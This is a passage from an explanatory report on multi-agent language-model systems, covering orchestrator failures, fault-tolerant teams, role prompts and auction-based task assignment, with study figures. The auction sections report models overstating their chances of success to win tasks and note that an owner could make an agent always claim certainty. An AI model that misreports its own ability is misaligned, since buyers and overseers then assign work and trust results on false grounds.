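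An orchestrator can also save money if its workers run a cheaper model. claudefa.st, a website about Claude Code, reports Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. Claude Fable 5 alone answered 90.8% of the problems correctly at $40.56 per problem. With Fable 5 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 5 as the workers, accuracy fell to 86.8% and the cost to $18.53 per problem. Each problem required reading about 31 million tokens. On an easier set that required about 0.37 million tokens per problem, the hierarchy did worse than Fable 5 alone, presumably because there was too little reading to make up for the overhead of delegating it.

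According to ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026), Anthropic advises companies to start with a single agent, find out where it fails and add others only for a demonstrated need. Extra agents make a system more expensive and harder to debug. Large projects can still be affordable. The Decoder reports that 64 Claude instances rewrote Bun in 11 days for about $165,000.

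Prompts that work for one model can fail with another. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite test, but Lin reports that the model took emphasized wording in the prompts too literally and went into runaway spirals, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

Since September 2026, Cursor has sold a product in which a user talks to one coordinator. The coordinator writes no code and can direct thousands of subagents. Lindh writes in *Introducing Projects* that engineers review each change closely at first, then less closely as the fixes hold up. One engineer's coordinator is on track to touch 20 to 100 sets of changes a day, and the engineer looks only at what seems to need attention. The product's heaviest users merge six times as many changes as before, but that figure doesn't show how many were good or how many anyone read.

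### Blaming the orchestrator

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (June 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how often the orchestrator causes a failure. They built four systems, one each for research reports, programming, web browsing and document search. Each had a GPT-4o orchestrator and two to four workers running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They ran the systems on seven benchmarks and sorted the failures by hand, attributing errors in planning or choosing a worker to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the workers.

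On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of the failures and the workers 32.3%. The orchestrator's share was highest in document search, at 79.0%, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Its share was lowest in web browsing, at 63.8%. Orchestrators commonly lost track of what the group had already done and then repeated steps or stopped too early.

These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's responsibility. Zhu and colleagues note that an orchestrator sometimes notices a worker's mistake and changes the plan in response. If the new plan fails, the orchestrator gets the blame, even though a worker made the original mistake. The shares also don't show whether a hierarchy fails more often than another structure. Showing that would take a controlled comparison of how errors grow.

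A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the orchestrator matters. Zhu and colleagues ran the same seven workers on 679 tasks, with a limit of 20 steps, and changed only the orchestrator's model. The group completed 44.1% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the orchestrator but only 11.7% with GPT-5.

More reasoning made some orchestrators worse. GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens on its low reasoning setting than on its high one, and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues think that a model's long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. Cursor's planners did well with GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, but they received one handoff note per task, while the orchestrator in this experiment had every worker's output added to its context.

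Zhu and colleagues also measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which worker to use next. If it picks worker i with probability pᵢ, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is 0 when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. They described how it changes over time t with the curve

H(t) = A · e^(−γt) · sin(ωt + φ) + β · ln(t + 1) + H₀.

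The first term represents swings in uncertainty that fade as the orchestrator works out the task. The second grows as reports accumulate in its context, and H₀ is a constant. The curve fit the data closely, but this is weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because the curve has six adjustable parameters and the main analysis covers only six steps. A more useful result is that replacing the workers' outputs with correct information reduced A, the size of the swings, from 3.16 to 0.49. This suggests that much of the orchestrator's uncertainty comes from the workers' reports.

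### A single point of failure

An orchestrator is a single point of failure because the rest of the group can't make up for its mistakes. If it makes a fatal planning error on 10% of tasks, the group can't succeed on more than 90%, however good the workers are. If each task also requires eight workers to do their parts correctly, and each does so 99% of the time, the group succeeds on about 83%. Recursive planners limit some of the damage, since a subplanner's mistake may affect only its own part of the task, but a mistake by the root planner can still affect everything.

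The orchestrator can also crash, which is easier to fix. If the system regularly saves the plan and the finished work, another agent can take over. A replacement doesn't help if the plan was wrong, because it will carry on with the same plan.

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, September 2026) tested a system with no permanent center. Each agent keeps its own list of other agents and what they can do, and the agent that receives a task assembles a team. Teams can take three forms. In a star, an orchestrator plans the work and hands it out. In a chain, each agent does its part and passes the plan to the next. In a mesh, several agents propose plans, rank them and revise the best until one is left. Agents regularly check whether others still respond, and a team can replace a member that fails.

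The test used ten workers running GPT-5.4-mini and HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia pages. Laws and Nita-Rotaru compared PANDA with three earlier systems. In one test, at least one agent crashed during every task. In another, one agent always returned an unrelated search result. The table shows the version in which each worker could search only half of the pages:

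| System | Correct, no faults | Correct, one faulty agent | Finished despite a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (star) | 25.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| AgentNet (chain) | 43.5% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Internet of Agents (tree) | 62.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| PANDA star | 45.5% | 49.5% | 100% |
| PANDA chain | 47.0% | 53.5% | 100% |
| PANDA mesh | 56.0% | 54.0% | 100% |

PANDA's star, chain and mesh teams all finished every task. Detecting and replacing failed agents therefore seems to matter more than whether a team has an orchestrator. However, the results don't separate orchestrator crashes from worker crashes, so they can't show how well a star team handles losing its orchestrator.

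The last column counts any answer as finished, right or wrong. The zeros are not very surprising, since the earlier systems had no way to recover from a crash and every task included one. PANDA's star and chain teams got more answers right with a faulty agent than without one. The fault probably didn't help them, so differences of a few points may be due to chance or to other differences between the tests.

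HotPotQA doesn't test whether such teams would work on longer tasks. Its questions take a few steps and have short answers, so a new agent can easily redo a failed step. But a worker that crashes halfway through a change to the login code may leave files that are inconsistent with each other. An unrelated search result is also easy to recognize, unlike a plausible report that misses the flaw. Laws and Nita-Rotaru showed that PANDA can assemble a team from as many as a million agents in milliseconds, but the teams that answered questions were chosen from only ten workers.

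## Assigned roles and roles agents choose

The workers in PANDA's main test had different information, since each could search only half of the pages. In many other teams, the "security expert" and the "database expert" are the same model with different prompts. People use "specialization" for both arrangements and for teams in which each agent runs a different model.

### Three kinds of specialist

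Telling an agent to act as a security expert usually changes the tone and format of its answer. It may also lead the agent to use what it already knows about security, but it adds no new knowledge. Including a list of the company's past break-ins in the prompt does add knowledge, and the list would be just as useful to an agent with another job title.

A single agent can play every role in a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) replaced separate agents running the same model with one agent that received each role's instructions in turn, within one conversation. With GPT-4o mini, the two versions of one workflow scored within 0.7 points of each other on all six main benchmarks. In a second workflow, the single agent scored up to 3.7 points lower. Splitting the roles among several copies of the model added little, though the tasks were short and so barely tested the benefit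 of separate context windows.

Giving agents different tools or information can add knowledge, because an agent that runs the tests learns something the others can't know. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) distinguishes roles that only name an identity from roles tied to a capability. Identity labels gave no gain over having no role, while the best form of specialization raised the F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items) by 58 points. An agent also has to use the tools it is given. When GPT-4o mini planned a trip with a prompt that called a tool optional, it never used the tool and produced no valid plan. It did use the tool when the prompt described the tool as the way to get prices.

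Different models can add both knowledge and independent judgment, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared different prompts with different models in groups of 2 to 16 agents. The agents ran three small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for majority voting:

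| What differs between agents | Best accuracy | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Variety of reasoning (K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 16 | 1.20 |
| Prompt | 66.0% | 8 | 1.35 |
| Model | 71.5% | 4 | 1.25 |
| Prompt and model | 76.9% | 2 | 1.52 |

The last column, which comes from a set of school science questions, measures how much the agents' written reasoning varies. A program turns each text into a vector and calculates how similar every pair of vectors is. The eigenvalues λⱼ of the resulting matrix, scaled to add up to 1, give

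K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ.

K* measures how varied the agents' texts are. It is 1 when all the texts point in the same direction and equals the number of agents when they have nothing in common. Giving agents different prompts made their reasoning more varied than using different models did, but raised accuracy much less. Agents can evidently word their reasoning differently and still make the same mistakes.

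Prompts helped more when the models also differed, and it isn't clear why. The first two rows may make the gain from mixing models look larger than it is, because they average over the three models, while a company would use the best one. In a pilot test, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The combination beat the best single-model workflow by at most 0.4 points, and on one set of programming problems it scored 5 points lower.

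### Role prompts and accuracy

Expert personas can make a model less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas, including a math expert and a safety monitor, across six models. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With the math expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

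Personas improved format and tone. A safety monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens the habits a model acquires when it learns to follow instructions, but interferes with its recall of facts. Models trained on long chains of reasoning did better at reasoning and coding when given a persona, whether or not it suited the task, so the extra text probably helped more than the expertise it described.

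*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested role prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. Choosing a suitable role for each question raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. Role prompts did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. They also produced longer answers with more technical terms, which may lead a judging model to overrate their depth.

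Personas have done little for groups either. In *MARS* (2025), several reviewers comment on an author's answer and another agent combines their comments. Giving the reviewers contrasting personas improved results only on MMLU, and only marginally. Aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections to correct answers, which could lead the group to change them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that neither the choice of personas nor their diversity affected a group's performance, although personas did give the agents a way to tell their roles apart.

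*ExRole* (2026) is an exception. It derived roles from records of how earlier teams had worked. These roles beat manual roles, random roles and no roles on two sets of questions that require several searches. But each role came with both a prompt and its own trained additions to the model's parameters, so the result is partly a case of using different models.

### Permission to submit

A role can also give an agent the power to make a decision. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of three agents that solved math and science problems. A Planner broke the problem down, an Executor worked out the answer, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit it. An evaluator that had the correct answer then passed the submitted answer or sent back a hint. Each team had up to six cycles.

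In a second version, all three agents got the same prompt, which told them only to continue the work together. The third agent still decided when to submit. Without roles, the agents mostly stopped dividing the work and each gave its own answer, but the first answer they submitted was correct as often as with roles.

Teams without roles recovered from a wrong first answer more often than teams with roles in all five combinations of model and benchmark, because the Reviewers often withheld approval, which left their teams with less feedback. When Yang, Thakur and colleagues kept the roles but forced one model's teams to submit in every cycle, those teams went on to solve 61.3% of the problems they had first failed, up from 19.8%. Among teams that had received the same number of verdicts, those with and without roles differed by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

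Whether a strict reviewer helps depends on what happens after it approves a submission. A strict reviewer looks bad in this test because a wrong submission does little harm and gets the agents a hint. The company with the login code has no evaluator that knows the answer, so if its reviewer approves too readily, the flaw reaches customers.

### Letting agents pick their roles

Designers can fix roles in advance or let them change during a run. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared these approaches using eight models, eight coordination protocols and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The paper reports more than 25,000 task runs, although its three series of tests add up to about 20,810. The tasks were synthetic and had four levels of difficulty, from a security review of one interface to a dispute between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief.

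Dochkina gives detailed results for four of the protocols:

| Protocol | What guides an agent's choice of role | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns the roles | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 | not given |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | not given |

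The groups of eight ran GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest levels, and the groups of 16 ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the second hardest.

In the sequential protocol, the agents work one at a time in a fixed order. Each reads what the earlier agents produced for the task, then chooses a role and contributes, or abstains if it has nothing to add. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team knows all the previous picks. In the shared protocol, all agents choose at the same time, so several may take the same role. The sequential protocol is slower, however, because the last of 16 agents has to wait for the other 15.

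The sequential protocol scored 44% higher than the shared protocol in the groups of eight and 14% higher than the coordinator in the groups of 16. It also beat the coordinator by about 12% with two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

These leads are weaker evidence for free roles than the paper's title implies. Agents choose their own roles in both the sequential and the shared protocol, so the 44% lead must come from something else, probably seeing finished work. The 14% lead could have the same cause, because the coordinator's workers run in parallel and can't read one another's output. Dochkina doesn't report testing a group that works in a fixed order with assigned roles, which would separate the effect of choosing roles from that of seeing finished work.

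A smaller comparison, with eight agents, tests free roles against fixed ones more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that only models above a certain level of capability benefit from organizing themselves, while weaker ones need a rigid structure. Two models are limited evidence for that conclusion, and GLM-5 seems to have had trouble only with a particular kind of freedom, since it did better in the sequential protocol than under a coordinator.

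Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the experiment, and groups of 64 invented 5,010, so the number seems to depend more on the tasks than on the number of agents. More than half of the names appeared only once. But a new name doesn't necessarily mean a new skill, since "security analyst" and "security reviewer" would count as two roles.

Claude chose to abstain 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. Dochkina treats abstaining as a sign that a model can judge its own competence. In one sequential test, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing (63%) had withdrawn voluntarily, although a chart in the paper puts the voluntary share at 38%. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents were idle, which helps explain why quality held steady between 64 and 256 agents, at 0.964 and 0.967. These were also the easiest tasks, so scores had almost no room to rise.

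### What the quality score measures

A judging model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina added the four scores and divided by 16, so the lowest possible result is 0.25. Starting the scale at 1 makes the percentage leads smaller. The 14% lead is 14.0 points against 12.3 out of 16. If each score had started at 0, the same judgments would have given leads of 21% and 87% instead of 14% and 44%.

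No people checked the scores, and Dochkina acknowledges that judging models may prefer longer answers. This could favor the sequential protocol, in which each agent adds to what is already there. It is also hard to explain why, in groups of 32 with a fixed structure, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina attributes this to strong models doing poorly under a rigid structure, but freeing Claude from fixed roles raised its score by only 3.5% in the direct comparison.

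The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show that 16 agents did better than one. It does give good reason to let agents read finished work before they choose what to do.

### Teams and their best member

A team with a real expert could adopt the expert's answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), the study of compromise mentioned earlier, tested whether teams do this. Four agents discussed each problem for four rounds, and the majority answer at the end became the team's answer.

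In two of the tasks, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. One agent knew the experts' reasoning about every item. A ranking's error was the sum of the distances between each item's place in that ranking and its place in the experts' ranking. On the Moon task, the team's error was 79% higher than the informed agent's when the team didn't know which agent was informed, and 82% higher when it did. On the sea task, the figures were 56% and 59%. In one discussion, the informed agent argued against moving a heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Older research that Pappu and colleagues cite found that human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is.

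Naming the experts helped more in a student election task, where each agent knew about a different candidate. The gap fell from 66% to 17%, though both figures are imprecise. The agents in all these tasks ran Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini, which are old and small.

For a second test, Pappu and colleagues gave teams of different and mostly stronger models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

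| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

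The paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member even when they know who it is. Those percentages compare teams that did not know which member was the expert with the table's last column, which assumes a perfect choice of member for every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 is 41%. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

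But the researchers named a new expert in these teams for each question based on which models had answered it correctly, which no team would know in practice. Without that help, the teams trailed the best single model on every benchmark, by two points or less on four of them and by 10.5 on math. A company that knew which model was best would have done at least as well by using it alone.

On questions like these, a group needs only one correct member if the others recognize that its answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič call such tasks disjunctive, a term from the psychologist Steiner's classification of group tasks. Averaging opinions suits other tasks, such as estimating a quantity, where one agent's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

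### Who was supposed to check

Assigning a role can show who was meant to check something, even if it doesn't improve the answer. If one of the nine reviewers was assigned to test logout and the flaw still got through, the company knows whose instructions and report to read first, which it wouldn't know if all nine had the same general prompt.

However, a role in a prompt is only a request. Yang, Thakur and colleagues point out that nothing makes an agent follow it or records whether it did. Older multi-agent systems defined duties outside the agents, so software could block or penalize violations. The researchers tried something similar by restricting what each role could write. The Planner's output had no field for an answer, and the Reviewer could only accept or reject the Executor's answer. This ensured that the answer came from the Executor, but 8% to 17% of runs used up their permitted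 retries without finishing, and overall accuracy did not improve.

The instructions may also be missing from the record. Orogat and colleagues planned the same trip with two popular frameworks for building agent teams. LangGraph, in which the developer lays out the steps, kept every prompt. CrewAI, in which agents delegate to one another by role, didn't expose its internal delegation prompts, so an investigator could not see exactly what one agent had asked another to do.

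Fixed roles can also leave gaps, like the one between the two files in the orchestrator's review. The company can create a role for checking how the parts fit together, but only if it foresees the need. In Dochkina's sequential protocol, a later agent can notice such a gap and take on the job, but it isn't required to and may abstain. Self-chosen roles also make it harder to learn from past failures, because a company can't look up how often its logout tester has missed a flaw if the next task has no agent by that name.

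## Assigning tasks by bids

In Dochkina's sequential protocol, an agent could sit out a task, but the protocol had no rule for comparing the agents that wanted to take part. An auction compares them by their bids and gives the task to the agent with the best one. A bid can be a price or a stated chance of success.

### Announce, bid, award, report

Smith (1980) designed the basic bidding procedure, in *The Contract Net Protocol*, for networks of computers that work together on problems such as interpreting readings from scattered sensors. A manager announces a task and its requirements, and agents that can do it send bids. The manager awards the task to one bidder, which does the work and reports the result. The winner can announce parts of its task in the same way, so a contract net can grow into a hierarchy.

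A bid can describe what an agent is able to do instead of naming a price. If the company with the login code announces a test of the logout function, one agent might reply that it can run two devices at once. An orchestrator would have to know this before choosing a worker. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, calls bidding mutual selection because agents decide which tasks to bid on and managers decide which bids to accept.

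The procedure needs many messages, since one announcement to a hundred agents can bring a hundred replies. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) adds that the procedure's basic form has only simple ways to handle a failed task.

### Why the second price

When bids are prices, an agent may ask for more than the work costs it. A second-price auction removes the reason to do so. Suppose running the login tests would cost three agents $3, $5 and $8 in computing, respectively. Each submits a secret bid. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid.

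If all three ask for exactly their costs, the first agent wins and receives $5, a profit of $2. It would still receive $5 if it asked for $4, but it would lose the job if it asked for $6. The second agent could win by asking for $2, but it would then receive $3 for work that costs it $5.

No other price can earn an agent more than asking for its cost, because its own price never changes what it receives when it wins. If the lowest rival price is above the agent's cost, winning is profitable, and asking for its cost makes it win. If the lowest rival price is below its cost, it would lose money by winning, and asking for its cost prevents that. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) sets out this argument for a related auction.

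If winners received their asking price, the first agent would try to guess its rivals' prices and ask for slightly less than $5. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents in auctions of this kind learned from experience how far to move their bids from their true values.

The argument for honest prices assumes that an agent knows its own cost, cares only about its profit on the current task and hasn't agreed on prices with its rivals. The auction also treats all three agents' work as equally good, so the cheapest agent wins even if it would miss the flaw in the login code.

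### Paying for work that may fail

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, adapted the second-price rule to work that may fail. Each agent reports its chance of success p and its cost c. If a success is worth V to the buyer, the agent's score is

V · p − c.

The agent with the highest score wins the task. The winner receives V minus the runner-up's score if the buyer accepts the work, and owes the runner-up's score if the buyer rejects it.

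Suppose V is $10. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of $3, so its score is 6. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of $1, so its score is 5. If both are honest, A wins and makes an average profit of $1. If B claims to be certain of success, its score rises to 9 and it wins. It then receives $4 when it succeeds and owes $6 when it fails, which averages to zero, so after paying $1 for computing it loses an average of $1 per task. If payment depended on the stated chance of success instead of the result, B would gain by exaggerating.

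The rule makes agents report what they believe, which may be wrong. If B believes it can't fail, it reports 100%, wins and loses money. As long as the buyer judges the work correctly, it comes out $6 ahead either way, so B's owner bears the loss. But a company that runs all the agents also owns B, so by choosing B it gets work worth an average of $5 after costs instead of $6.

On six sets of questions, this auction gave better average quality over a range of costs than five methods in which a central program picks the model. The lead ranged from 0.03 to 3 points. However, the forecasts came from small networks trained on each model's past answers, not from the models themselves.

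### A cheap agent and an expensive one

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) ask when bidding beats a fixed rule for assigning work. In their model, a buyer can use a cheap agent or a more capable, expensive one. Each agent learns whether it can do the task before bidding. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that can't do the task doesn't bid, and the cheapest agent that can do it wins.

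Suppose a solved task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 and can solve half of the tasks, while the expensive one costs $4 and can solve 80%. Whether one can solve a task is independent of whether the other can. The table shows the average result per task, counting computing as the only cost:

| Rule | Tasks solved | Cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
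| Always the expensive agent | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Both at once | 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Cheap agent first, expensive one if it fails | 90% | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Bidding | 90% | $2.10 | $6.90 |

Bidding does best because no agent works on a task it can't solve. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, in their model, bidding is never worse than the first three rules. They don't compare it with the fourth, which gets most of the benefit without bids. But the fourth rule needs a reliable way to check the result, such as a set of tests, and it takes longer when the first attempt fails.

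The gain from bidding depends on agents having information about the task that the buyer lacks. If they have only their average success rates, the cheap agent needs $2 per success to cover its costs and the expensive one needs $5. The cheap agent then wins every task, so bidding is worth $4, the same as always using the cheap agent.

The same happens if the cheap agent wrongly predicts that it can solve every task. It again wins them all, and the value falls from $6.90 to $4. If only the expensive agent is overconfident, the value falls less, to $6.50, because that agent wastes money only on tasks that neither agent can solve.

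A company that runs a few well-known models might learn their strengths more accurately than the models can report them. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that an agent has tools, instructions and stored information as well as a model, and that the buyer may not be able to see these when another firm operates the agent.

### How well models predict their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models for their chance of fixing each of 93 real software problems in one attempt, and for the number of tokens they would need. They compared the forecasts with actual runs:

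| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

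The models solved similar shares of the tasks but stated very different chances of success. Fradkin and Krishnan scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Only the two Claude models' forecasts scored better than stating the model's average success rate for every task. The other four models' forecasts could still be useful, because the score also penalizes a model that understates its chances by the same amount every time, and a buyer could correct for that.

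Models are far too confident on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks that require changes to several files. Before any work began, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of success averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 70% and solved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 64% and solved 27%. Between the two studies, Opus 4.5's average forecast fell by only about 12 points, while its success rate fell by more than 50. This comparison is rough because the prompts and software also differed.

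An auction also needs forecasts that distinguish the tasks a model will solve from those it will fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model had given a higher forecast to a task it solved than to one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. Claude reached 64%, GPT 62% and Gemini 53%, with wide margins of error. The forecasts contain some information, but much less than the ideal bidders in the example have.

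### What the forecasts did to the auctions

In a simulation, Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even:

(token cost + penalty · (1 − p)) / p.

The penalty for failure was $2, and a model won a task if its price was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Ignoring the small token cost, a stated 93% chance of success gives a price of about 15 cents, while 63% gives $1.17, above any possible limit. So Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although each had solved 80.6% of the tasks. Each model bid alone against the limit, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when models compete.

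Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which six models bid on 50 of the tasks. Each model stated a price and its chance of success, and the market ranked the bids by

p · (value − price) − (1 − p) · penalty − expected cost.

If the winner failed, a different model could try once. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts each. To test whether bidding caused the improvement, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a single model that read the tasks and assigned them. This router solved 27 tasks, while a second run of the market solved 23. The gain over GPT-5.2 therefore seems to come from having different models available rather than from bidding.

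The market did worse the second time mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won tasks that other models were more likely to solve. The ranking formula did little to prevent this because it multiplies the penalty by the bidder's own stated chance of failure, so an agent that claims to be certain of success faces no expected penalty.

When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its past success rate and overconfidence before it bid, the market solved 28 tasks. All these differences are small, since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks. The tools mattered more than the way of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 tasks when it had software that let it run tests and revise its work.

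### Agora's corrected bids

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, correct the agents' confidence before comparing it. A planning model splits a question into at most four steps and merges those that belong together. For each resulting piece of work, every suitable agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A program trained on how often agents were right on similar tasks converts this into a calibrated confidence p̂. The bid is

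p̂^γ − β · C,

where C is the agent's price and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, reduces the effect of differences between high confidences. The agent with the highest bid does the work.

Suppose a cheap agent states 0.95 and an expensive one states 0.80, but adjusting for past results lowers these to 0.60 and 0.75. Their costs are 0.2 and 0.6, and γ is 1. With β at 0.1, the bids are 0.58 and 0.69, so the expensive agent wins. Raising β to 0.5 changes the bids to 0.50 and 0.45, so the cheap agent wins.

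Zhou and colleagues tested Agora with two models at a time, giving cost almost no weight. The table compares it with the better of the two models and with an auction that used uncorrected confidence:

| Benchmark | Better model alone | Uncorrected bids | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
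| SPIQA (figures and text in papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (math with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did better than the better model on all five benchmarks with the correction, but worse on four of them without it. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right figure and the other was better at reasoning about it. Agora assigned most of the searching to the first model.

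Some of these gains have causes other than the auction. AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of 3.8 points is about one problem. On MMLU-Pro, the auction itself apparently accounts for less than one of the 3.8 points. Splitting the questions into steps accounts for 1.9, and another 1.2 apparently came from updating the correction with the right answers during the test, which is possible only when something can check each answer.

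On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Agora answered 43.0% of the questions exactly right. A simple router that looked up similar past questions, without asking for bids, reached 42.4%.

Agora needs one extra query for each piece of work each agent could do. With four pieces of work, that means eight queries for two agents and 400 for a hundred. The queries can run in parallel and each returns a single number, but an agent still has to read the task to answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting only a few promising agents bid when the group is large.

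The computing used for bidding matters less when tasks are long. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes SALE, a system in which four Qwen3 models of different sizes each bid with a short plan. All four models grade every plan, and the system weighs the grades against the estimated cost. The auction used less than 1% of the computing, because carrying out a plan could take millions of tokens. SALE solved 67.3% of search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, at a 42% lower price per token. On programming tasks, it solved 61.1%, compared with 58.4%, at a 25% lower price. Judging a plan may be more reliable than trusting a model's stated chance of success, but the graders all belong to one model family and may overlook the same flaw.

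### Who sets the bid

In Agora, the agent supplies a number, but the platform decides how far to trust it, adds the cost and computes the bid. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that goes further and predicts each agent's quality, speed and cost from earlier work. Its payments reward the clients who submit tasks for being honest, but it assumes that agents are honest about their costs. Such a system resembles a central router that uses auction calculations to assign tasks.

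The difference matters when agents belong to different owners. The argument for the second-price rule applies to agents that choose their bids and gain or lose by them. Agora doesn't pay its agents, so they get no reward for giving an accurate number, and an owner who wanted more work for an agent could instruct it to always answer 1. Correcting the agent's answers against its past results would limit the benefit, but only after it had failed enough times.

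Computed bids are easier to investigate than prices that agents choose themselves, because an overseer can see the parts of the bid and not just the total. If Agora gave the login review to an agent that missed the flaw, its records could show the agent's stated confidence, the corrected confidence and the cost. The overseer could then tell whether the agent had overrated itself, the correction had failed or the company had put too much weight on saving money.

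### Fifteen tasks, three structures

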